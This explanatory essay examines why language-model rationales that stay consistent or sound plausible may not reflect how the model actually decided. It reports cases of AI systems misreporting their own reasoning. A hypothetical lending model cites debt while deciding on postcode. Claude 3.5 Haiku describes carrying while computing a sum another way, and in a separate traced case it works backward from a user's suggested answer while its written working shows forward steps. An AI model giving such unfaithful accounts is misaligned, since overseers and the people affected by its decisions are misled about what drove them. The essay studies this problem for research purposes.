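# Why consistent language-model rationales can still be unfaithful

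## Consistency, plausibility and faithfulness are different properties

A large language model can make a decision and give a reason for it in the same reply. Given a loan application, for example, it can output "reject" and add that the applicant carries too much debt. That stated reason is the model's rationale, which research papers also call a "self-explanation" or "natural language explanation". An easy way to check a rationale is to give the model the same application several more times. If it gives debt as the reason every time, most people would start to believe that debt is why it rejected the application.

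A rationale is consistent if it stays the same and faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. It can have either property without the other, so faithfulness can't be inferred from consistency alone. Plausibility makes this gap hard to notice because people have little reason to look further when a rationale sounds right.

Some evidence suggests that people treat consistency as a sign of reliability. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. When participants grew more confident, one reason they gave was that ChatGPT had repeated the same answer. In a larger experiment with 308 people, participants went along with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was internally consistent, and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself.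 These findings are only loosely relevant here because the questions were factual, the contradictions were within a single reply, and the explanations were arguments that an answer was correct, not accounts of why the model gave it.

### Where rationales come from, and why they vary

A post-hoc rationale comes after the answer. In a toy example from *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), a model has to judge whether "3! = 2×3" follows from "3! = 1×2×3". It outputs "entailment", then adds that 1×2×3 means 2×3. The added text may correctly describe how the model reached its answer, but it cannot have contributed to that answer because the model had already given it.

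A model writes its chain of thought before its answer. For example, it works out that 3! is 1×2×3, which is 6, and then picks 6 from the options. Because the working is already in the model's input when it generates the answer, the working can influence the answer. This gives a chain of thought a way to be faithful that a post-hoc rationale lacks, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In a test that Parcalabescu and Frank describe, the experimenter changes the working to read 1×2×3 = 8, and an unfaithful model still answers 6. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites studies in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning text, and the models still gave accurate final answers.

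Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model for an explanation may also change its decision. In that case, the decision it explains is not quite the one it would have made without being asked.

Why would the same model, given the same application, offer different reasons on different occasions? The answer lies in how models produce text. They do it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function, in the form that *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives, turns those scores into probabilities:

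pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the model's operator can choose. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the program then draws the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose a model has written "We rejected the application because of the applicant's" and has only two possible next tokens, "debt" with a score of 2 and "missed" with a score of 1. It samples "debt" about 73% of the time at temperature T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so this one choice can determine which reason the whole rationale gives.

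At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input produces the same text every time. In practice, commercial services still vary slightly, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines. Ten identical rationales at temperature zero therefore provide little more information than one. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistency in Language Models* that high temperatures make a model look less consistent than it is, because they force it to use tokens it would normally avoid. A figure for how often a rationale recurs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

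### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard definitions come from an opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). It defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate the two.

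Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with a separate component that learns to write explanations from ones written by people. This component gets good at sounding like a person giving reasons, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to what the model did. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If a lending model rejects an applicant because of their postcode and outputs "rejected because of the postcode", the explanation is faithful, though most applicants would find the reason absurd. Faithfulness only requires the model to report its reason accurately, so it doesn't show that the model's judgement was good.

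Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

Asking people whether an explanation seems faithful therefore doesn't establish whether it is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do better at a task without being faithful. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the highlights that look better, and their results improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system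 decides.

Plausibility is the easier property to measure, but the result still depends on who judges it. Researchers usually collect ratings or compare the model's explanation with one a person wrote. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a doctor may recognise as wrong a diagnosis that a lay reader finds convincing, and that people give different, equally valid reasons for the same judgement. Comparing rationales with a single reference explanation will therefore give some good ones low scores.

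Faithfulness is also hard to define, because there is no settled account of what a model's "true reasoning process" is or how to compare one such process with another. Jacovi and Goldberg concede this. They also argue that any explanation short enough to be useful must lose information, so nearly every explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no standard, and they call for degrees of faithfulness instead. Identifying the true reasoning process is not a problem for the invented lenders below, because their rules are known by construction, but it remains one for real models.

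The same distinction applies when language models explain human choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates predicting a choice, producing a believable reason for it, and tracking what caused it, and argues that good evidence for the first two does not establish the third. A system that combined an accurate predictor with a separate generator of persuasive reasons would do well at the first two, even if those reasons did not track the causes.

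### Kinds of consistency

"Consistency" is a looser term than "plausibility" or "faithfulness". Novikova and colleagues reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition. Authors coin their own definitions, use very broad ones, or leave the term undefined. For rationales, it helps to ask what is being compared with what.

Repeat consistency is how much a model's rationales agree when it answers the same question many times. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, measure it on medical exam questions. They put each question to a model ten times at temperature 0.7, convert each rationale into a vector that represents its meaning, and average the similarity over all 45 pairs. They also ask the model to list the clinical concepts behind each answer, then measure the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of concepts they share by the number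 that appear in either. Text similarity can be high even when concept overlap is low, since passages about the same patient may read alike but rely on different findings.

A test of consistency across paraphrases changes the wording of a question but keeps its meaning. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a model completing "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". The model is inconsistent if it answers NBC once and ABC once, but if it answers ABC both times it is consistent but wrong. Rationales can be tested the same way. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing and then rank the features that mattered. When the researchers changed the prompt, agreement between ChatGPT-5's rankings averaged about 0.6, on a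 scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

Consistency across similar cases means that a model gives the same kind of reason when the facts change slightly, for example to two applicants with nearly the same finances. Consistency across models means that different systems cite the same grounds when they reach the same answer. Bolla and colleagues also measure consistency across models, using the same overlap of concepts.

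Applied to rationales, all of these comparisons set words beside words. The score can be perfect while the decision never enters the calculation. (Paraphrase tests often compare answers instead, as the Seinfeld one does, but then the rationale drops out.)

Behavioural consistency is the degree to which a model decides altered cases as its stated reason implies it should. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) illustrates this with a hiring question. Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, turns down a candidate for a software job. The experimenter asks for an edit to the résumé, five words at most, that would change the answer, and the model replaces a biology degree with a computer science degree. The edited résumé is a counterfactual, a copy of the input with something changed. The experimenter then submits it in a fresh session, so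 that the earlier request for a different answer cannot influence the model. If the answer is now "yes", the model has behaved as its explanation implied.

Bolla and colleagues use ablation, deleting a cited concept from the question and asking the model again. In their worked example, about a newborn with several abnormalities, a model cites five concepts. Deleting any of three, including the cardiac abnormality, changes the answer, while deleting either of the other two, one of which is the facial features, does not, so the score is 0.60. A third approach tests whether rationales help an outsider predict what the model will do on other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they raise the accuracy of other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so rationales do carry some information about the model's behavior. Researchers dispute whether any such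 test measures faithfulness itself. Parcalabescu and Frank hold that tests on outputs measure only self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

"Self-consistency" has different meanings in different work. Madsen and colleagues use it for the check on the résumé, Novikova and colleagues use it for explanations that stay stable over similar inputs, and in a well-known decoding method it means agreement among sampled answers. Results about one of these do not carry over to the others.

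### Two lenders

A hypothetical example shows how the three properties differ. Two lenders each use a language model to decide on loans, and both models reject the same applicant, who has high debt, two missed payments and a certain postcode. Each lender then asks its model ten times why it rejected the applicant.

Lender H's model rejects applicants based only on their postcode, yet its rationale cites high debt in 10 of 10 samples. Lender R's model rejects anyone who has high debt or missed payments, and does not use postcode. Its rationale cites the debt in 5 samples and the missed payments in the other 5.

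H scores much higher than R on repeat consistency. Both rationales in each of H's 45 pairs cite the same fact, so its average overlap is 1. For R, only 20 of the 45 pairs match, which gives 0.44. A reviewer who ranked the lenders by this score would trust the wrong one. H approves the loan if the applicant's postcode changes but the debt and missed payments stay the same. It still rejects the loan if the debt is paid off but the postcode stays the same. The postcode is an omitted factor because it shifts the decisions but the rationales never cite it.

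R's rationales pass the same test. R would reject a person with this much debt and a spotless payment record, and also a person with two missed payments and no debt. Either fact is sufficient for rejection, whatever the other facts are. A rationale that cites only the debt is incomplete, but the reason it gives is true. It would become false if it added that the debt was the only obstacle.

Some working definitions of faithfulness would count R as unfaithful. One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find beneath existing tests implies that a system is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations for similar inputs and outputs, and R does so for identical ones. They present the assumption as other researchers' practice and leave its merits for later debate. It rests on the idea that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. This is true of R, which uses the same rule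 all ten times, but one rule can have more than one true short description. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a different reason to doubt such assumptions: language models vary from run to run and react to trivial changes of wording, so a difference between two explanations may reflect only that.

Two further lenders fill in the remaining combinations.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Rejects on high debt alone; cites debt in 10 of 10 | Lender H: rejects on postcode alone; cites debt in 10 of 10 |
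| Varying | Lender R: rejects on high debt or on missed payments; cites each in 5 of 10 | Rejects on postcode alone; cites debt in 5 of 10 and missed payments in 5 of 10 |

All four sets of rationales can be plausible, since people expect a lender to care about debt and missed payments. Within each row, the two sets could match word for word. Someone who reads only the rationales can therefore tell which row a lender belongs to but not which column, however many samples the lender supplies.

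## The case for treating consistency as evidence of faithfulness

Nobody knows the rule a real model follows, and a consistent rationale might be more likely to be faithful than an inconsistent one. Consistency looks worthless as evidence in the example of the two lenders only because the example fixes their rules in advance. The case for treating consistency as evidence draws on logic, the theory of psychological testing, and how people weigh testimony from several witnesses.

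### Contradictory rationales cannot all be true

Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant and generates ten rationales for the decision. Six give debt as the only reason, and four give only missed payments. If the model reached the decision the same way every time, at least four of the rationales are false. The number of faithful rationales can be no larger than the largest group of compatible ones, so this limit is highest when all the rationales agree.

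The argument is valid, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. "Because of the debt" does not contradict "because of the missed payments" unless one of them is presented as the complete explanation, so Lender R's rationales can vary and all be true. The argument also assumes that the decision process is the same on each run. A model that writes a chain of thought first could reach the same rejection in different ways on different runs, and each rationale could then be accurate for its own run. When all ten rationales agree, the argument rules none of them out, so anywhere from zero to ten could be faithful.

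In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) look for a different kind of contradiction, one that can occur within a single explanation. They assume that an explanation of why a model chose one answer should count against the opposite answer. In their example, GPT-4 cites a hotel review's heavy use of positive language both when asked to explain why the review is truthful and when asked to explain why it is deceptive. Each explanation sounds plausible on its own. But if positive language supports both verdicts equally well, it cannot be why a model chose one over the other, so the explanation must omit whatever decided the answer.

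Their measure, PEX (short for prediction-explanation consistency), borrows the idea of "weight of evidence" from statistics: how far a piece of evidence shifts the odds of a hypothesis. For an explanation e of answer a to question q, the basic score is

C(e) = log [ M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, ¬a) ]

where M is the probability the model assigns and ¬a is the opposite answer. An explanation that the model would write equally readily for either answer scores log 1, which is 0. The probability of a long passage is hard to estimate and depends on its length, so the experiments use a version that follows from Bayes' rule:

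C′(e) = log (odds of a after reading e) − log (odds of a before reading e)

The odds of an answer *a* are its probability under the model divided by the probability of the opposite answer. Suppose the model gives "truthful" a probability of 80% from the review alone, or odds of 4 to 1. If adding the explanation raises that to 90%, or 9 to 1, the score is log 9 − log 4 = 0.81, using natural logarithms. If the explanation lowers it to 60%, the score is −0.98, even though "truthful" is still the more likely answer. Zhao and Daumé count scores above 2 as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent.

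Zhao and Daumé trained three small open models to spot fake reviews on TripAdvisor and Amazon, then tested their explanations. Each model gave a verdict and then its main reasons, so the rationales were post hoc. Most explanations scored below zero, meaning that they made the model less likely to give its own answer. The share was 61.7% for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 85.6% for Mistral.

Zhao and Daumé infer that these explanations are unfaithful, which assumes that zero is the right cutoff. A model that gives its answer a 99% probability has to rise to about 99.9% to score 2, while a drop to 97% scores −1.1. The before and after figures also come from different prompts, because the explanation is added under the label "Analysis", which is absent when the model answers from the review alone. This change of format could itself lower a confident model's confidence. A comparison of three prompt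 wordings found moderate to strong agreement in how they ranked the explanations. But a ranking stays the same if every score falls by the same amount, so this agreement can't show how many explanations should score below zero.

To raise the scores, Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations for each review and ranked them by PEX. They then trained the models on examples from the top and bottom of the ranking, using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred text more likely and rejected text less likely. Average PEX rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points but stayed below zero in three of the six combinations of model and dataset.

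The researchers also tested whether faithfulness rose, using as a proxy how well "student" models could learn to predict the original model's verdicts. They trained the students on 10 or 20 of those verdicts, with or without the explanations, then tested them on new reviews without explanations. Faithful explanations should teach the students more about how the original model decides. The table gives the students' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

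| Model explained | Dataset | Verdicts only | With original explanations | With explanations after PEX training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | TripAdvisor | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2 | TripAdvisor | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5 | TripAdvisor | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral | Amazon | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama-2 | Amazon | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5 | Amazon | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

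Explanations with higher PEX improved the student's score every time, by 1.5 to 9.7 points over the original explanations. This supports the view that more consistent explanations are also more faithful, at least for the kind of consistency PEX measures.

The middle column does not fit that view well. Mistral's original explanations of TripAdvisor reviews had an average PEX of −5.6, yet they improved the student's score by 10.7 points. PEX training then added only 3.6. If those explanations were simply unfaithful, they should not have helped the student so much. PEX may give low scores to some explanations that carry real information about the model, or the student test may measure something besides faithfulness. The original models scored over 90 on the task, so a student that learned from the explanations how to spot fake reviews would match their predictions more often, regardless of what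 those models had relied on.

A high PEX score does not establish faithfulness either. An explanation can score well by repeating the answer, since a model that has just read "the review is truthful" will probably give that answer. In one example from Mistral, the explanation scores −2.7 before the training and 2.0 after it. The later explanation begins by stating that the review is truthful, and it misquotes a complaint about the "view" as one about a "gift". Lender H would also do well on the basic formula, because its model writes about high debt when it rejects people and not when it approves them. Zhao and Daumé claim only that PEX is a necessary condition for faithfulness, as their title indicates.

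### Reliability limits validity

Psychological questionnaires can similarly give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (Groh, 2025) describes classical test theory, in which every observed score is the sum of a true score and an error. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. If people take the same test twice and the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of results equals the reliability. Validity here means the correlation between the test and whatever it should be measuring.

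Spearman's attenuation formula, given in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, connects the two:

ρ(X, Y) = ρ(Tₓ, Tᵧ) × √(ρₓ ρᵧ)

The observed correlation between a test X and a criterion Y equals the correlation between their true scores, ρ(Tₓ, Tᵧ), multiplied by √(ρₓρᵧ), where ρₓ and ρᵧ are their reliabilities. Neither the true-score correlation nor the reliabilities can exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed √ρₓ. A test with a reliability of 0.49 therefore has a validity of at most 0.70.

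To apply this to rationales, suppose we ask a lending model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much debt affected its decision on each of a thousand applications. The ratings are faithful to the extent that they track debt's real effect. If repeated ratings of the same application vary so much that their reliability is only 0.49, their correlation with the real effect can't exceed 0.70. More consistent ratings would raise that limit, so inconsistency is evidence against faithfulness.

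The formula sets only an upper limit on the correlation. With perfect reliability that limit is 1, but the correlation between the true scores can still be zero. An adult's shoe size, for example, comes out the same every time but is useless as a measure of vocabulary. The term "true score" makes this easy to miss, because it means the average result over endless repetitions of the test. If a model always cites debt, then "debt" is its true score, regardless of what its decision was based on.

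High repeat consistency may not even amount to high reliability, because reliability depends on how well ratings distinguish between cases. If Lender H's model rates debt at 90 for every applicant it rejects, its ratings agree perfectly but don't distinguish one rejected applicant from another. The ratings have no variance, so the ratio that defines reliability becomes zero divided by zero.

The ceiling is hard to estimate because agreement between repeats equals reliability only if the errors are independent. Groh considers the case where something other than the true score, such as the testing situation, pushes both results the same way. If true scores are stable, the correlation between the two sittings is the reliability plus (1 − reliability) times the correlation between the errors. If the errors on the test with a reliability of 0.49 correlate at 0.8, the two sittings correlate at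 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.8, or about 0.90, which psychologists conventionally call excellent. Someone who took that figure as the reliability would put the ceiling at 0.95 when it is still 0.70.

Groh writes about people taking tests, so applying the work to language models is an analogy. It seems a fair one, because repeated samples share the same model and usually the same prompt. If the application form lists debt first, for instance, that could bias every rationale towards debt. Conversely, agreement understates reliability when the trait itself changes between sittings. With a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8 between the true scores, the two sittings correlate at only 0.72. For the same reason, a model that decided on different grounds in different runs would look unreliable even if it reported those grounds correctly each time.

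### Agreement is strong evidence only if the attempts are independent

If two people who have never spoken write down the same number plate, they probably both saw the car. A similar argument applies to rationales. Suppose a model chose at random among four plausible reasons each time it explained a rejection. The chance of ten rationales all giving the same reason would be (1/4)⁹, about 1 in 262,000, so ten matching rationales practically rule out random choice.

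Self-consistency decoding, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses answers by agreement. A program samples several chains of thought for one question and takes the most common final answer. If five samples end in 6, 6, 6, 8 and 5, it returns 6. The idea is that sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer by different routes, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. The proportion of samples that agree, here 60%, can also be used to measure confidence. The method counts only the answers, so the reasoning doesn't have to agree.

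Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, make more use of the explanations to estimate confidence in an answer. For a multiple-choice question, they sample several explanations from the model and give each a logic score by asking the model how likely it is to follow logically from the question. They add each explanation to the prompt and record the probability of every answer. The confidence in an answer is the average of its probabilities, weighted by the logic scores. For example, suppose three explanations get logic scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and lead the model to answer B with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The weighted confidence in B is 0.81, against 0.68 for a plain average.

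The logic check is needed because a bad explanation can also produce a firm answer. Becker and Soatto's example is "the answer is always (a)", which would lead the model to choose (a) every time. They also found that an explanation's likelihood under the model was a poor guide to whether the answer it supported was right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the likelihoods of GPT-3.5's explanations for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. A rationale that keeps recurring is one the model is likely to generate, so this finding weakens the case for treating recurrence as evidence even that the answer is correct.

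Their method predicts correctness fairly well. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Over five datasets, GPT-4-turbo averaged 0.859 with their method and 0.801 with the best alternative, which uses the proportion of sampled chains of thought that agree. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gain was only from 0.789 to 0.802. Their confidence scores were no closer to the actual rate of correct answers than the best alternative's, and for GPT-3.5-turbo they were further off.

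Neither method was designed to detect faithfulness. "Stable" in Becker and Soatto's sense means that plausible explanations keep leading to the same answer, even if they give different reasons. Lender R's model could get the same confidence score as Lender H's because every explanation leads to rejection. The textbook chapter *Validity* makes the general point that the same scores can be valid for one purpose and much less valid for another. Agreement among samples may be a good guide to whether an answer is right while revealing little about why the model gave it.

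Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*, provide some evidence that whether an answer is correct and whether its explanation is faithful are separate questions. They collected over 23,000 decisions from two small Llama models, with five post-hoc explanations of each. By hiding words in the question, they estimated which words mattered most to the decision and which to the explanation, then correlated the two rankings. For one model on a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation was 0.186 when the answer was right and 0.182 when it was wrong. Across both models and all datasets, the gap never exceeded about 0.01, and its direction varied. The correlation is only a proxy for faithfulness, but if correct answers had more faithful explanations, these results would probably show some sign of it.

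The remaining argument, from independent witnesses, fails because ten samples from one model are not like ten witnesses. The random draws may be independent, but they all come from the same probabilities, so taking more of them only gives a better estimate of what the model tends to write. A model that faithfully reports debt as its reason and a model that cites debt out of fixed habit will both cite it in all ten samples, so the samples can't distinguish them. The earlier calculation ruled out random choice, but it doesn't rule out a fixed habit, which is more worrying.

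Asking other models would reduce the dependence somewhat, but those models did not make the decision and have no access to what the first model relied on. If five of them are given the application and all name debt, their answers agree only on what would be a good reason for rejection.

### People relax when explanations are consistent

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw no explanation went along with wrong answers about 73% of the time. A consistent explanation raised that figure by about ten percentage points, while a contradictory one lowered it by only three or four. People who saw consistent explanations of wrong answers were also the most confident and the least likely to want to ask a follow-up question. The contradictions had arisen by chance in the explanations for three questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of these results.

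In the smaller study with ChatGPT, inconsistency prompted people to check its answers. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had changed the year of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, asked about it for three more rounds, and reached the right answer. When participants repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts, their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases, partly because they saw the same answer again. They changed their answer in only three cases.

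The materials from the larger experiment also allow a rough check on whether such confidence is deserved. They included 24 explanations, 12 for right answers and 12 for wrong ones. ChatGPT wrote each one to defend an answer the researchers had specified, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. All three explanations that contradicted themselves defended wrong answers, but so did 9 of the 21 consistent ones. Finding no contradiction therefore lowered the chance of a wrong answer only from 50% to 43%.

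## How a model can repeat one reason while deciding on another

A model can cite debt every time, whatever it based the decision on, because the process that writes a rationale need not use the process that made the decision. The decision is y = f(x), where x is the loan application and f is the rule the model follows. A post-hoc rationale comes afterwards, so it has the form e = g(x, y), where g turns an application and a verdict into a stated reason. The rule f affects the rationale only through the verdict it produces.

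Suppose one model rejects applicants based only on high debt and another based only on postcode, but both generate rationales with the same function g, which cites debt whenever a rejected applicant has a lot of it. For 100 applicants with high debt whom both models reject, the two sets of rationales are identical, but only the debt model's are true.

The models differ only in their decisions. If an applicant has no debt but lives in the wrong postcode, the model that decides on debt approves the loan, while the one that decides on postcode rejects it. Since the applicant has no debt, the rationale for the rejection must cite something else, perhaps a short credit history, and a reader who sees only that rationale will find nothing odd in it.

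In the formula, g has access only to the application and the verdict. In a real language model, the same network produces both the verdict and the rationale, and its attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Traces of how the model reached its verdict could therefore reach the rationale. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this produces introspection, citing an argument that a model explains its prediction by the same process that made it, without any information about that process. That argument may be too strong, since some experiments suggest that models have some limited self-knowledge. But even if the traces are available, g can produce consistent rationales without using them.

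### Every model is consistent at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the same input should always produce the same text, so every model should get a perfect score for repeat consistency, even an untrained network that outputs gibberish. The score therefore can't indicate faithfulness. In practice, outputs still vary slightly, but this variation comes from the way the software runs and doesn't indicate faithfulness either.

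At higher temperatures repetition does carry information, but only about which words the model prefers. Return to the model that has to choose between "debt" and "missed" as its next token. If the score for "debt" is higher by d, the softmax formula gives

P("debt") = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

With d = 1 and temperature T = 1, the model picks "debt" 73% of the time, and ten samples all cite debt only about 4% of the time. With d = 4 and the same temperature, these figures rise to 98% and 83%. Keeping d at 1 and lowering T to 0.1 raises the chance that all ten samples cite debt above 99.9%.

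When a model consistently gives the same reason across repeated samples, the gap between the scores of the possible reasons is large compared with the temperature. That gap may be large only because text about rejected loans usually mentions debt.

### People give the reasons an outsider would guess

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

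Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it. The knit or sheerness of a stocking is a plausible reason to prefer it, but its place on the table is not. People tend to share these ideas about causes because they learn many of them from their culture.

If that is right, someone who knows only the outline of the situation should give much the same reasons as the person who made the choice. Nisbett tested this with another researcher, Bellows. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre, and varied five things:

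- whether the file described the applicant as attractive
- whether it gave her superb academic credentials
- whether she spilled coffee during her interview
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The readers judged the applicant on four qualities, then reported how much each factor had influenced each judgement. Observers who never saw the file estimated the same influences from one-line descriptions. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the observers' guesses and with the real effects.

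| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The reports matched the observers' guesses on every judgement but matched the real effects only for intelligence. The observers' guesses matched the real effects on intelligence just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson explain this by saying that the culture has clear ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent, and that these ideas were correct in this case.

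Reports that come from a shared theory will be stable, because the same question brings up the same theory each time, and they will agree from person to person, even if nobody observes their own mind. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test of self-awareness, in which a person's report has to be more accurate than an observer's guess.

The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and they may often have been right that something else mattered more. Each correlation in the table is also calculated from only five points, the averages for the five factors.

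The main published objection, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their data do not hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants how they should respond. It also argues that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test of whether people have access to their own thinking. In the intelligence judgement, for example, the observers were right, so a participant who could observe her own reasoning would also have agreed with them.

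So people whose reports agree with outsiders' may still have self-knowledge, but stable, widely shared reports can't establish that they do. The same limit applies to language models. A model's training text includes many explanations of why lenders reject people. The model could learn from them which reasons usually go with a rejection, as the observers had learned what usually makes someone likeable, without learning anything about the rule behind its own decisions.

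### A model that adds one way and describes another

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's explanation of its arithmetic with its internal workings. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 using pathways that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95.

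When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also traced the calculation within this conversation and found the same pathways, so the chat had not made the model switch to carrying.

The description is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But the pathways contain no carried 1. Instead of carrying, the model uses an estimate of the sum's overall size.

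Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* how they identified the pathways. The neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original using features, which are simpler units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, then removed the weak connections. To see what each arithmetic feature does, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

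The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which Ameisen and colleagues tested by interfering with that model directly. When they reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. It kept the right tens digit but gave the last digit of 9 + 9, as one would expect if separate pathways handle size and last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, which ends in the last digit of 6 + 6. The model answered 91 instead, and the researchers warn against giving the exact numbers much weight.

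The method could have missed a carrying step. The replacement model for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it left part of the original's activity unexplained. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why information moves from one part of the text to another. By default, it leaves out features whose suppression matters. Lindsey and colleagues say that they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes.

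Other studies of addition make this less likely, though they looked at different models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposes that the models add by manipulating it. Ameisen and colleagues regard the pathways they found as roughly a high-precision and a low-precision version of that method. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) finds that models look only one digit ahead when they add. This works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more than two, where carrying is more complicated. A model that used the full school method would not have this limit.

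Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch in Haiku to two kinds of learning. The model learns to explain addition (g in the earlier notation) by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add (f) through training that adjusts the network until its answers are right. Imitation would also make the explanation stable, because people nearly always describe addition in terms of carrying. But the study reports only one exchange, so it shows that the explanation was inaccurate but not how often the model would repeat it.

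Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it can give one reason and decide on another. The essay *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* divides the reason for an answer into the chain of thought, which is the only part a reader can see, and whatever caused the model to write it.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku handled a request to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the tracing indicated that it had got this figure by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Its written working, however, started with the cosine and multiplied it to reach the answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working consistently led to the new one.

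### Training can fix the story and leave the decision alone

After learning from text, many models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes them more likely to give replies that people rate highly. A rater can see the application, the verdict and the rationale, but not the rule that produced the verdict. If two rationales accompany the same rejection, the more convincing one gets the higher reward. Replacing a postcode rule with a debt rule doesn't increase the reward unless it changes some of the verdicts.

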